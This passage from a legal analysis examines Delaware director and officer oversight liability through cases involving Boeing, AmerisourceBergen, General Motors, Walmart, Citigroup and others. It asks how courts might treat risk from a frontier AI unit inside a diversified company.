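- at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety;
- a chair of the board who was not also the chief executive.

Boeing had also made promises to the government. In January 2021 it entered into a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors hold off on a criminal charge while the company meets certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to strengthen its compliance program, including its controls on manufacturing records. In May it settled three FAA cases about its oversight of suppliers for a civil penalty of about $27 million, which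 it could reduce by making certain corrections.

These agreements gave the directors a reporting system to point to in a later suit, but they also made it hard for anyone on the board to say that manufacturing quality had seemed unimportant.

### The door plug and the second suit

On January 5, 2024, the left door plug of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX flew off at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plug is a panel that fills an unused exit, and its loss left a hole in the side of the plane. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

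Federal investigators found that the plug had no bolts holding it in place. The fuselage had come from Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems with defective rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to remove four bolts and open the plug. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers fixed the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. They made no record of the removal and did not have the work inspected.

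The FAA grounded 171 planes and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. Its audit found 97 alleged cases of noncompliance. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. A federal judge rejected a proposed guilty plea, observing that it was unclear what the breach was. In May 2025, Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement that included another $444.5 million for the families of those killed in 2018 and 2019.

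Pension funds from Oklahoma and Ohio sued 25 current and former directors and officers, including Calhoun. Like Marchand in the Blue Bell case, they had first used Delaware's inspection statute to obtain company documents. This time the documents helped the defendants, who filed about 150 exhibits, many of them board papers. Nobody disputed that the judge could check the complaint against the exhibits.

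The papers described a very different board from the one in the first suit. It met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety every time. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 and received regular reports on safety incidents, manufacturing defects, employees' concerns and repair work. It met within a day of the blowout, and some of its members joined an inspection of the Renton factory two weeks later. The audit committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks.

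Given that record, the plaintiffs could not say that the board had no reporting system. They argued instead that the reports were red flags, and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to describing them. Zurn quoted a line from the defendants' brief, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She thought the plaintiffs' argument would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty.

### What counts as a red flag

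Under the earlier decisions that Zurn collected, directors have to act on bad news only if it shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The need to act must also be as clear as the court required in the MetLife case.

The plaintiffs' strongest allegation on this point concerned "stamping", the marks workers use to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Managers had identified improper stamping as a compliance risk in 2022 and 2023. They told the board that they had studied its causes, added training and simplified instructions, but admitted that noncompliance had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet" brought meaningful improvement. The judge concluded that the board was hearing about a problem management was working on, and had no sign that the directors themselves needed to step in.

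That is a generous reading of three years without progress on a known rule violation. It is easier to defend as a finding about bad faith, because directors who keep hearing about new attempts to fix a problem are unlikely to believe they have abandoned their duty.

Ordinary business risk does not support an oversight claim. The directors knew that Boeing's workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, that recruiting was difficult and that suppliers' defects were causing repairs. They also knew that planes often moved down the assembly line with work unfinished, which employees then had to complete out of sequence. All of this made mistakes more likely, and some of it is how the door plug came to be missing its bolts. But Zurn treated these as matters of running a factory, on which courts defer to directors' judgment.

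In her view, a warning also counts only if the board received it. Boeing had to keep a record whenever workers removed and replaced parts, but it had none for the door plug. Reports to the directors mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA, and the plaintiffs argued that some of these concerned removal records. They based this on a sentence in the later plea agreement, but could not show that the directors had known what the FAA's notices were about.

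The directors' failure to ask what the FAA was investigating looks more like carelessness than bad faith, though one might expect them to have asked after promising the Justice Department better manufacturing records. The result creates an awkward incentive, because a summary too vague to alarm directors also can't be used against them.

Finally, a warning has to be about something similar to what later went wrong. Directors had received reports of debris left inside planes, unapproved parts, poor tool control, and retaliation against employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf. The plaintiffs said these problems could make planes unsafe, but they did not plead that any of them contributed to the blowout. Zurn called such reports yellow flags at best.

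The Lion Air crash would probably still pass these tests. It was an unmistakable warning, every director knew about it, and the same software caused the next crash. It is less certain that the crash signaled a legal problem and not only a business one, but a plane that dives because of one bad sensor raises an obvious question about whether it complies with federal safety rules. So the 2026 decision does not imply that the 2021 one was wrong.

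### Production targets and the federal suit

The pension funds also argued that the board had approved production schedules Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modeled this argument on a 2011 decision about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money.

Zurn saw little resemblance. The plaintiffs did not allege that the targets themselves were illegal, and their own complaint described Boeing delaying production increases when defects or regulators' orders required it. At the end of 2022, for example, managers told the board about problems with staffing, quality and suppliers, and postponed the next year's targets by several months.

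Finally, the plaintiffs argued that directors facing securities claims in a Virginia federal court could not judge this suit impartially. That court had allowed the claims, which concerned Boeing's statements about safety, to proceed. The judge answered that the federal claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about its oversight, while the suit before her concerned the oversight itself. The federal court had also not explained its reasons in enough detail for her to draw conclusions about bad faith.

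She dismissed the whole suit. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the dismissal was with prejudice, meaning the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again.

### Did the second ruling narrow the doctrine?

Lawyers at Fried Frank, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, think it probably did. They say the ruling takes a narrower view of red flags than other recent decisions and gives directors more deference in deciding how to respond to bad news, even news that the company is violating regulations. Two of them, Gail Weinstein and Steven Epstein, also worked on the 2021 post that placed the first Boeing ruling in a series of losses for directors.

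Nelles and colleagues say instead that the ruling "reinforces" existing limits. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and the individual defendants, so they have an interest in presenting the result as settled law. Their description does fit the ruling's tests for a red flag, which all came from earlier cases. But the ruling may be new in how readily it let management's efforts to fix a violation outweigh reports that the violation was continuing.

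Fried Frank's lawyers also list facts that set the case apart from suits that have survived dismissal. Boeing's board had spent years overhauling its approach to safety. There was no evidence that the board had chosen to break safety laws or delay complying with them, as the directors of Regions Financial allegedly did in *Brewer v. Turner*. The blowout also caused only minor injuries.

The first two facts bear directly on bad faith. The third should matter less in a suit over the company's losses, since a grounded fleet and a cap on production are expensive even if nobody dies. It may still have mattered in practice, because a judge may find it harder to excuse the same board reports after 346 deaths. The Boeing suits differed in this respect as well as in the boards' conduct, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of that conduct.

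Even so, the directors' conduct explains the results better than the number of injuries does. In the first suit, the lack of a safety committee and regular safety reports counted as evidence of bad faith partly because airplane safety was "mission critical." By the second suit, Boeing had both the committee and the reports. Airplane safety was still just as central to the company, and Zurn did not suggest otherwise, but she noted that the law does not expect directors to know everything, even about mission critical operations.

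### From the largest business to a smaller one

The two rulings are a better guide to what a board must do about a mission critical risk than to which risks qualify at a diversified company. Boeing had three substantial businesses, but the dangerous one brought in most of its revenue and profit, had a single main regulator and was the one the public knew the company for. Both of King's factors, product concentration and heavy regulation, were present.

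A plaintiff suing over a smaller business could point out that Zurn never relied on Boeing's segment figures in 2021. She stressed that safety was essential to the business and that regulators governed it, and both could also be true of a business that brings in a tenth of a company's revenue. Being smaller also doesn't make a business less dangerous to human life. The defendants would reply that Boeing's business was so plainly dominant that she had no reason to measure it, and that nobody should infer a rule about small businesses from her silence.

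The defendants have the stronger argument on precedent, because a court's failure to discuss an undisputed point decides very little. The plaintiff's argument is stronger on what directors must have known. Directors can be well aware of a danger for reasons other than revenue, but the plaintiff would need to show where that awareness came from, whereas at Boeing it was enough to point out that the company made airplanes.

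A failure in Boeing's defense business would have been a harder case. That business produced 23% of the company's revenue and 13% of its profit in 2018, and a judge would have had to decide whether either share was enough to make it mission critical, or whether the share mattered at all.

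## When the failure sits in a small part of a large company

For a company that builds frontier models but makes most of its money from other businesses, AmerisourceBergen is a closer comparison than Boeing, whose stockholders sued over the business that brought in most of its money. AmerisourceBergen, which renamed itself Cencora in 2023, is one of the largest drug wholesalers in the United States. It owned a pharmacy in Dothan, Alabama, that put drugs for cancer patients into syringes. The pharmacy contributed very little to the company's profits but ended up costing it $885 million.

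### The syringe pharmacy

Drug manufacturers put slightly more in each vial than the label states so that a doctor can reliably draw a full dose. AmerisourceBergen's pharmacy pooled the contents of the vials, including the surplus, and filled syringes from the pool. This produced more doses than the company had paid for, so it could resell the vials it no longer needed to open. The pharmacy eventually made more than a million syringes a year.

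It had registered with Alabama's pharmacy board but not with the FDA, and so avoided federal inspection and the safety rules for companies that repackage drugs. Prosecutors concluded that it worked in an unclean environment and that the syringes were contaminated with filth. They also said AmerisourceBergen had left the whole program out of its standard regulatory audits. In *AmerisourceBergen Corp. To Pay $625 Million To Settle Civil Fraud Allegations*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York put the program's profit at $2.3 million to $14.4 million a year, and at least $99.6 million in total over 13 years. AmerisourceBergen's operating income was around $1 billion a year toward the end of that period, so even the program's best year would have supplied only 1% or 2% of it.

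A unit's revenue is a poor guide to how much it can cost its parent. In this case, a subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2017 and paid $260 million, and the company settled civil claims for $625 million the next year. The total was almost nine times what the program had earned. *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* (Glasscock, 2023) recounts that the board agreed to keep negotiating after hearing that penalties and tripled damages could exceed $6.6 billion.

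Stockholders sued the directors and three officers in 2019. In August 2020 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock refused to dismiss the suit. According to Potter Anderson's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, he thought the board probably had no effective reporting system for the pharmacy, but he relied mostly on the red flags the directors had allegedly ignored.

This ruling applied the "mission critical" label to a company more complex than Blue Bell. According to McLaughlin and McGovern, Glasscock reasoned from the company as a whole. AmerisourceBergen made, packaged and distributed drugs in a highly regulated industry, and the pharmacy had allegedly broken rules on drug health and safety. Those rules were mission critical for a drug company, so a breach of them in Dothan was mission critical too.

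A committee of the company's board later described the same facts more narrowly, concluding that the pharmacy's own operations were not mission critical. Both descriptions are accurate, because drug safety was central to AmerisourceBergen but the syringe pharmacy was a marginal part of it. Whether such a failure counts as mission critical depends largely on which description a judge adopts, and no Delaware court has explained how to choose.

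The ruling also fits poorly with King's idea that a mission critical risk has one primary regulator. In 2003 the head of regulatory affairs told the board that the company's primary federal regulator was the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and that the FDA was one of several others. States were then the main regulators of pharmacies that prepared drugs to order, and lawyers disagreed about when the FDA's rules applied to those pharmacies.

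### How the syringe suit ended

A month after losing the motion, AmerisourceBergen's board set up a special litigation committee, which lets independent directors take back control of a derivative suit. The committee soon had only one member, Dennis Nally, a former chairman of PwC's international organization who had joined the board after the 2020 ruling. Over seven months, he and his lawyers interviewed 67 witnesses and reviewed about 220,000 documents. *Appellee Special Litigation Committee's Corrected Answering Brief* (Cencora Special Litigation Committee, 2024) describes the warnings very differently than the complaint does.

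| Warning | The stockholders' account | The committee's account |
|---|---|---|
| A 2007 report on compliance by the law firm Davis Polk | The board ignored its finding that the cancer-drug units were outside the company's compliance system | The report found that the company met basic legal requirements, and the board heard at least eight updates on improvements |
| A 2010 whistleblower suit by Michael Mullen, a fired executive | The directors knew about the suit and did nothing about the program | Until 2016 the board knew only of a version about billing and kickbacks, and outside lawyers had reviewed those concerns |
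| A federal search and subpoena in 2012 | The board's minutes did not mention the subpoena | The chief legal officer told the board about the search a day later, and lawyers briefed it at every meeting until the pharmacy closed in 2014 |

The third row shows how much can depend on a company's records early in a lawsuit. AmerisourceBergen had given the stockholders minutes that were almost entirely blacked out. Glasscock read the complaint in the stockholders' favor and, because the minutes showed no mention of the subpoena, inferred that the board had never discussed it.

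The committee had other evidence of good faith. Alabama's inspectors had visited the pharmacy five times between 2007 and 2013 without an adverse finding on safety or sterility. Jane Henney, a director and former head of the FDA, had told the board that she did not consider the pharmacy a drug manufacturer.

The stockholders were unconvinced. In *Appellants' Corrected Opening Brief* (2024), Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan and the other funds said that the pharmacy's clean rooms routinely tested positive for bacteria and that about 100 syringes a week contained floating particles. They objected that the committee had declined to rely on the Justice Department's notes of what witnesses said. They also quoted the department's allegation that people "at the highest levels of the Company" had known of and approved the program.

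In November 2023 Glasscock dismissed the suit at the committee's request. He found that Nally was independent, had investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds for his conclusions, but he did not decide whether the directors had done their job. He wrote that the law holds directors to account only for failures "so grossly apparent that they amount to bad faith", not for falling short of best practice. Traynor (2024) affirmed the dismissal for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc*, nine days after hearing argument.

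Lawyers rightly cite the 2020 ruling as evidence that a tiny unit can support an oversight claim. But the claim recovered nothing, and the only person who investigated it for the company thought the unit was not mission critical. Glasscock recorded that view without relying on it, so he neither withdrew nor confirmed the "mission critical" label in his second ruling.

### Opioids and infant formula

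Many of the same directors faced a second suit, over opioid painkillers. AmerisourceBergen was one of three major opioid wholesalers, and federal law required it to watch for suspicious orders. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $6 billion toward a national settlement, and it had spent over $1 billion on its defense, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Says Demand Not Excused Against Pharma's Board* (2023).

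The stockholders in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022) had unusually good evidence. They had gone to trial to obtain the company's internal records and received thousands of pages. Vice Chancellor Laster thought the complaint described a viable claim and wrote that the directors were "wrapped in" red flags. But he dismissed the suit because a federal judge, after a trial in West Virginia, had found that the company had not broken its duties on opioids. Laster reasoned that this finding made the directors unlikely to be liable.

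The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him on December 18, 2023, holding that he should not have used another court's findings of fact to dismiss the complaint. The company formed another special committee, but this time the case ended in a settlement, reached in August 2025. The company was to receive $111.25 million, according to *AmerisourceBergen Corporation*, a page by KTMC, a law firm for the stockholders. That amount is less than 2% of what the company had agreed to pay over opioids.

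Opioids are a doubtful example of a small unit. They were one of many categories AmerisourceBergen sold, but it sold them through the distribution business that made up most of the company. A plaintiff could call them a product line or part of the core business with equal accuracy.

Walmart's pharmacies are a clearer example, because Walmart is mainly a grocer and general retailer. All health products together brought in about 7% of its revenue in fiscal 2020, and prescription opioids were a fraction of that. In 2011 Walmart signed an agreement with the DEA about how its pharmacies would handle controlled drugs. Stockholders later sued, alleging that the company's leaders knew it was not keeping its promises. In November 2022 Walmart agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle opioid claims by states and local governments. In April 2023, in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust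 Fund v. Walton*, Laster let the stockholders' suit go forward in part. It settled in 2024 for $123 million.

A written agreement with a regulator is especially useful to plaintiffs when the company is diversified. It identifies one activity among hundreds and states what the law requires there, and senior people usually learn of it. A plaintiff who has one can spend less effort arguing that the activity is central to the company.

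Abbott Laboratories sells medical devices, diagnostic tests, medicines and nutrition products, and infant and child nutrition made up about 10% of its $43 billion in revenue in 2021. In February 2022, Abbott recalled formula made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in infants, and the plant's closure worsened a national shortage. In 2024, a federal court in Illinois allowed stockholders' claims against the company's leaders to proceed at least in part. Like Blue Bell's case, Abbott's involved contaminated food and federal inspections, but most of Abbott's business had nothing to do with the plant. Abbott is an Illinois corporation, so the ruling does not bind Delaware's judges, though courts elsewhere often follow Delaware's approach to these claims.

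### Suits that failed

The deadliest failure in this group did not lead to a viable claim. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 13 million vehicles over faulty ignition switches, took a $1.5 billion charge and paid a $35 million government fine, according to Potter Anderson's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litig*. Some switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. By the following summer, people had blamed the switches for more than 100 deaths.

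Glasscock dismissed the stockholders' suit in June 2015. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015), he found that the board had adequate systems for assessing risk and that the pension funds could not identify warnings the board had consciously ignored. Employees had known about the faulty switches for years, but the board did not learn of them until 2014. *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, objected that the ruling left directors with no duty to ensure that a reporting system was strong enough to alert them to deadly defects.

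The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *In re General Motors Company* (2016) one day after argument. Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell opinion three years later, presided and evidently saw nothing wrong with the dismissal at the time. A plaintiff with the same facts would have a better argument today, because vehicle safety is central to a carmaker and general risk controls might no longer be enough, but the decision still stands.

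Two suits concerned parcel companies that delivered untaxed cigarettes to people's homes. UPS had promised New York's attorney general in 2005 that it would stop. In *Horman v. Abney* (January 2017), the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against UPS's directors because the board had a reporting system and the stockholders had not shown that clear warnings reached the directors. Four months later a federal judge ordered UPS to pay $247 million over the deliveries, and an appeals court cut the amount to about $98 million in 2019. FedEx had made a similar promise and paid about $35 million to settle with New York State and New York City. Its directors knew that the governments were suing, but in *Pettry v. Smith* (2021) the Court of Chancery found no sign that the directors had responded in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2022.

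Capital One had a small unit that provided banking services to check-cashing shops in and around New York, some of which had ties to organized crime. The board received reports that the bank's controls against money laundering were weak, along with management's plans to improve them. In *Reiter v. Fairbank* (2016), the Court of Chancery held that these reports did not show that directors knowingly tolerated illegal conduct. In 2021 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau fined Capital One $390 million, and the bank admitted that it had willfully failed to maintain an effective program against money laundering.

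UPS and Capital One both incurred their largest penalties after the suits against their directors had failed. An early dismissal is therefore weak evidence of how serious the underlying problem was. A later finding that the company broke the law does not make the dismissal wrong, since a company can break the law without its directors knowing.

### Does a unit's share of revenue predict the result?

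The table covers eight suits. Companies report revenue by broad segment, and several of the units involved were too small or too mixed with other business to have a published figure.

| Company and unit | Share of revenue | Deaths or penalties | Main regulator | Centrality in the ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, ignition switches | Vehicles about 97% (2014) | More than 100 deaths blamed on the switches | Federal highway safety agency | Decided before the "mission critical" label | Dismissed 2015, affirmed 2016 |
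| Abbott, infant formula | About 10% (2021) | Reports of infant infections and deaths | FDA | Alleged failures in food safety at one plant | Survived in part, 2024 |
| Walmart, pharmacies | About 7% (fiscal 2020, all health products) | $3.1 billion settlement | DEA | Rested on what leaders allegedly knew | Survived in part 2023, settled for $123 million |
| AmerisourceBergen, opioids | Not published | More than $6 billion settlement | DEA | Rested on alleged red flags | Dismissed 2022, revived 2023, settled for $111.25 million |
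| AmerisourceBergen, syringes | Not published; at most 1% or 2% of operating income | $885 million | Alabama pharmacy board; FDA disputed | Drug-safety rules mission critical | Survived 2020, dismissed 2023 |
| Capital One, check cashers | Not published | $390 million fine | Federal bank regulators | Decided before the label | Dismissed 2016 |
| UPS, cigarettes | Not published | About $98 million after appeal | New York State and City | Decided before the label | Dismissed 2017 |
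| FedEx, cigarettes | Not published | About $35 million settlement | New York State and City | Rested on the board's response | Dismissed 2021, affirmed 2022 |

Revenue share is a poor predictor of which suits survived. The largest business in the table was at issue in a suit that failed, and one of the smallest was at issue in a suit that survived. The share also depends on how the unit is defined. Vehicles brought in nearly all of General Motors' revenue, but the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, the models best known for the defect, had gone out of production years before the recall, so counting only those models makes the share zero. The failed suits would then all concern very small activities, and revenue share would look like a better predictor.

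The size of the loss doesn't predict which suits survive a motion to dismiss either. AmerisourceBergen's $885 million and Capital One's $390 million are closer to each other than either is to the opioid settlements, yet the first suit survived and the second did not. Danger to life seems to be a better predictor, because all four surviving suits concerned drugs or infant formula, while the cigarette and check-cashing suits failed. General Motors is a large exception, since that suit failed even though lives were in danger.

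The results correlate more closely with the date of the ruling. The three suits decided before *Marchand* all failed, and four of the five decided afterward survived at least in part. But adding MetLife's suit, which failed in 2020, would make that four of six.

Eight rulings are too few to establish a rule, especially when two involve the same company and most took the stockholders' allegations as true. The sample is also skewed, because stockholders tend to sue after a heavy penalty or a public disaster. A small unit whose failure led to neither would not appear here.

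What directors knew and how they responded explain the results better than any number in the table. Glasscock decided both the General Motors case and the AmerisourceBergen syringe case. At General Motors, nobody had told the directors about the switches until 2014. The AmerisourceBergen complaint described a consultant's report, a whistleblower's suit and a subpoena, with no response from the board. Capital One's directors were hearing about management's efforts to fix the problem, much as Boeing's were before the door plug blew out. This pattern is unsurprising because it is close to the legal test itself. Still, it suggests that a frontier AI unit's modest revenue would matter less if a plaintiff had documents showing what directors knew. Without them, the plaintiff would have to rely on the risk being central to the company, and only the syringe ruling offers much help with that.

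### Can a board follow every unit?

Directors of large companies object that they cannot watch everything their companies do. The syringe pharmacy's chief pharmacist, for example, usually reported to the head of operations at a cancer-drug distributor. That distributor belonged to a specialty group, one of the two main parts of AmerisourceBergen. The board met formally five to seven times a year for most of the period, and following every unit of that size would have left it little time for anything else.

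Courts have mostly accepted the premise and let boards rely on managers to decide what to report to the board. AmerisourceBergen's compliance committee reported to an ethics committee, which reported to the board's audit committee. The audit committee met 74 times from 2012 to 2018, and 26 of those meetings included a specific update on the compliance program. Glasscock thought it reasonable to conclude that this system covered the pharmacy, even though prosecutors had said the company left the program out of its regular audits.

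Managers' judgment about what to pass on can strongly affect what a board learns. The company's regulatory staff noticed that the pharmacy's syringes lacked labels for specific patients. In-house lawyers decided that state law allowed this, and nobody told the board. The stockholders gave a far more alarming account of a related problem, saying that two senior officers had learned that 92% of the program's prescriptions contained fraudulent patient information. If the lawyers made an honest mistake, the directors are not to blame for it. But a board that hears only about what managers consider illegal will learn late about dangers that managers have misjudged.

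Directors also do not have to apply one unit's lessons to another. In 2012 MetLife agreed with regulators to improve how its life insurance business found people it owed money to, but it did not make the same improvements in its pension business. The court agreed that the two lines were analogous and that a prudent person might have seen the connection, but, as McLaughlin and McGovern report, it held that missing it did not imply bad faith. For a company that deploys AI in several businesses, a known problem with one product would not automatically count as a warning about the rest.

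This tolerance has limits. In the 2020 syringe ruling, Glasscock held that citing the law firms the company had hired was not enough by itself to answer the claim that the board had failed to act. A general system may be adequate for most of a large company's units, but not for one that carries a mission critical risk.

Directors have to identify the exceptional unit before anything goes wrong there, which is difficult in practice. AmerisourceBergen's board might have found the syringe pharmacy by asking which units could harm many people or expose the whole company to penalties, but it would not have found it by looking at revenue.

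### The executive in charge of the unit

An executive who runs a single unit does not have that excuse. In January 2023, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring harassment and committing it himself.

Laster tied the duty to the officer's job. A chief executive or chief compliance officer is responsible for the whole company, while other officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas and report serious warnings upward. An especially glaring warning might require an officer to report it even if it falls outside their area. Liability still requires bad faith. Vice Chancellor Will dismissed an oversight claim against a company's former president in *Segway v. Cai* in December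 2023, and stressed that the standard is just as high for officers as for directors.

Stockholders had already used this kind of argument in the syringe case. They said Steven Collis, later AmerisourceBergen's chief executive, was the pharmacy's president throughout the program, and John Chou was its general counsel for seven years. Glasscock let the claims against them and a third officer proceed in 2020. Nally later found no evidence that any of the three knew the business was illegal.

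Under the McDonald's decision, the executive who runs a frontier AI unit would find it harder than the board to argue that the risk was peripheral. Frontier models are that executive's whole job, whereas the board of a diversified company has many other subjects to oversee. A catastrophic model failure is about as central to the executive's job as listeria was to Blue Bell, so a judge could infer more readily that the executive knew the subject needed attention. The duty to report also discourages executives from keeping bad news inside the unit, since deliberately withholding a serious warning risks personal liability. Passing the warning on puts the board on notice.

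Officers are more exposed than directors in another way. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies protect senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not in derivative suits. A stockholder suing on the company's behalf could therefore add a claim that the executive was grossly negligent, without having to prove bad faith.

Getting such a claim into court is harder, because a board with no liability of its own can usually decide impartially whether to sue. The McDonald's case ended this way in March 2023, when Laster dismissed the claims against the directors and, as a result, the claim against Fairhurst. In the syringe case, the claims against the officers survived in 2020 because suing them would have drawn attention to the directors' own alleged failures. A claim against the head of an AI unit would probably need a similar link to the board, unless the directors themselves decided that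 the company should sue.

The executive's formal position also matters. Delaware's statute on jurisdiction over officers covers a company's most senior executives, including those its securities filings list among the highest paid. The head of an AI laboratory may rank just below that group or hold a post only in a subsidiary, and could then argue that the McDonald's decision does not apply.

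## Risks that run through every business line: Exxon, the banks and cybersecurity

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon offer frontier models as products and build them into other products. A dangerous flaw in one model could therefore appear in several businesses at once, unlike contamination at a syringe pharmacy or missing bolts on one type of airplane. A plaintiff might expect this to help their case, because a risk that affects the whole company is easier to call central than one in a small unit.

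Climate change is a similar company-wide risk for an oil company, as mortgage losses are for a bank and hacking is for almost any business. In suits over these risks, courts have put less weight on how central the risk was than on whether the company had broken the law or only taken a lawful risk.

### Climate risk at Exxon

If governments tax or restrict carbon emissions, oil and gas fields that look profitable today may not be worth developing. In 2019, ExxonMobil stockholders brought a derivative suit in a Texas federal court over the company's handling of this risk. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the suit concerned "proxy costs" of carbon, which are the future costs of emissions that a company assumes in its planning. The plaintiffs alleged misconduct in how Exxon used these figures to value its assets and estimate its reserves, and in its statements about them. They also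 said that climate policy would strand some of Exxon's assets, meaning they would lose their value early.

ExxonMobil (2020) asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that an independent majority of its board had decided in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that the suit was not in the company's interest. This defense did not depend on how important climate risk was. Exxon relied on a New Jersey statute because it was incorporated there, and the law of the state of incorporation generally governs directors' duties wherever the suit takes place. ExxonMobil (2021) repeated this argument and added that the court should disregard new allegations that the stockholders had not first put to the board.

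The latest filing listed in the database is Exxon's reply brief of October 29, 2021. The database lists no ruling on the 2021 motion, and the suit's present status is unclear. No court is known to have ruled, in this suit or any other, on whether a risk at Exxon is mission critical.

Even a ruling on Exxon's motion, for either side, might not have addressed how central climate risk is to the company. Under Delaware's futility test, judges often examine the alleged oversight failure itself. Exxon's argument instead concerns the board's later refusal to sue, and whether the directors who made that decision were independent and had looked into the claims properly.

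The suit is more useful as an example of how plaintiffs can frame a claim about a company-wide risk. How much climate risk an oil company should accept is largely a business question, but securities law governs what the company tells investors about its reserves and the value of its assets. The stockholders therefore challenged Exxon's figures and statements. If a company misdescribed its AI safety practices, stockholders worried about AI could likewise base a claim on the false statement rather than on the danger itself.

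The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is also unlikely to help. It happened seven years before *Caremark* and thirty years before *Marchand*, so a court that ruled on a suit soon after the spill could not have applied either decision.

Future suits against Exxon's directors will probably fall under Texas law. The company had been registered in New Jersey since 1882, and its board recommended a move to Texas in March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Shareholders approved the move on May 27 with 71.3% of the vote, on a preliminary count, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan* (2026). Two firms that advise investors on how to vote had opposed it, arguing that it could let Exxon make it harder for shareholders to sue, as Texas Public Radio's *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas* (2026) reported. A 2025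 Texas law reduced the threat of such suits, according to Dang and Kumar's *Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas* (2026). Delaware's decisions on mission critical risk do not bind courts applying New Jersey or Texas law.

### Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and business risk

Losses on loans and investments are among the most central risks a bank faces. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup built up exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, that its stockholders put at $55 billion. Much of it came from securities that Citigroup had assembled from mortgages and other debts and sold to investors, sometimes with a right to sell them back at the original price. In January 2008 the bank announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

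Stockholders brought an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors. Chandler (2009), then chief judge of the Court of Chancery, dismissed it in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

The stockholders listed many public events as red flags, including a 2005 newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of mortgage lenders and the downgrading of mortgage bonds. Chandler thought these showed, at most, that the directors had made bad business decisions. The directors could have learned from them that the market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was doing wrong. The bank also had an audit and risk committee, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007.

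Chandler mainly argued that a bank makes money by taking risks, and that deciding how much risk to accept for a given return is the core of a director's job. A huge loss doesn't prove that the directors decided badly, because they may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky. A judge who knows the outcome is also likely to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. In a footnote, Chandler asked why directors liable for failing to predict a crash should not also be liable for failing to profit from it.

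He saw the duty of oversight as a way for directors to discover and stop fraud and crime inside the company. Two weeks earlier, the same court had let stockholders of the insurer AIG proceed with a suit alleging pervasive fraud by its top managers. The Citigroup complaint contained no similar allegations.

Several of Citigroup's directors were financial experts who sat on the risk committee, and the stockholders argued that these directors should have seen the crisis coming. Chandler replied that expertise does not raise the standard of liability, although what a director knows and understands is relevant to whether the director acted in bad faith. An AI researcher on a technology company's board would therefore face the same test as other directors, but might find it harder to claim not to have understood a warning.

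The other part concerns a tool that Citigroup had used in more than one business. The bank had paid about $120 million over its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Some of those dealings used structured investment vehicles, separate entities that borrow for short periods to buy longer-term assets. Citigroup later used such vehicles to invest in subprime mortgages and had to rescue seven of the vehicles. The stockholders argued that the Enron scandal should have put the directors on alert. Chandler disagreed because the two uses were unrelated. The MetLife court later took a similar view of separate business lines, but that reasoning would be weaker for AI products that all ran on the same flawed model.

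Chandler allowed that a claim over business risk might succeed "under some set of facts." Gentile and Christensen (2009), lawyers at a firm that had defended the case, thought he was recognizing a duty to oversee business risk for the first time, but that the duty would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. The Delaware courts were less sure that the duty existed when they considered the question again in October 2011, in a suit against the directors of Goldman Sachs.

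Goldman's stockholders argued that its pay practices had encouraged reckless and unethical trading. Vice Chancellor Glasscock considered the alleged misconduct and the business risk separately. Goldman had created mortgage-linked securities, sold them to clients and bet against them. This was risky, including for Goldman's reputation, but not illegal in itself, so it was not a red flag.

The stockholders alleged that in a deal called Abacus, Goldman had not told the buyers that John Paulson, a hedge fund founder who was betting against the underlying mortgages, had helped choose them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Goldman with fraud, and Goldman settled. Selling this kind of security was a lawful business risk, but hiding who had designed it could be a violation. But Glasscock held that one such deal was not enough to show that the directors had willfully ignored illegal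 conduct.

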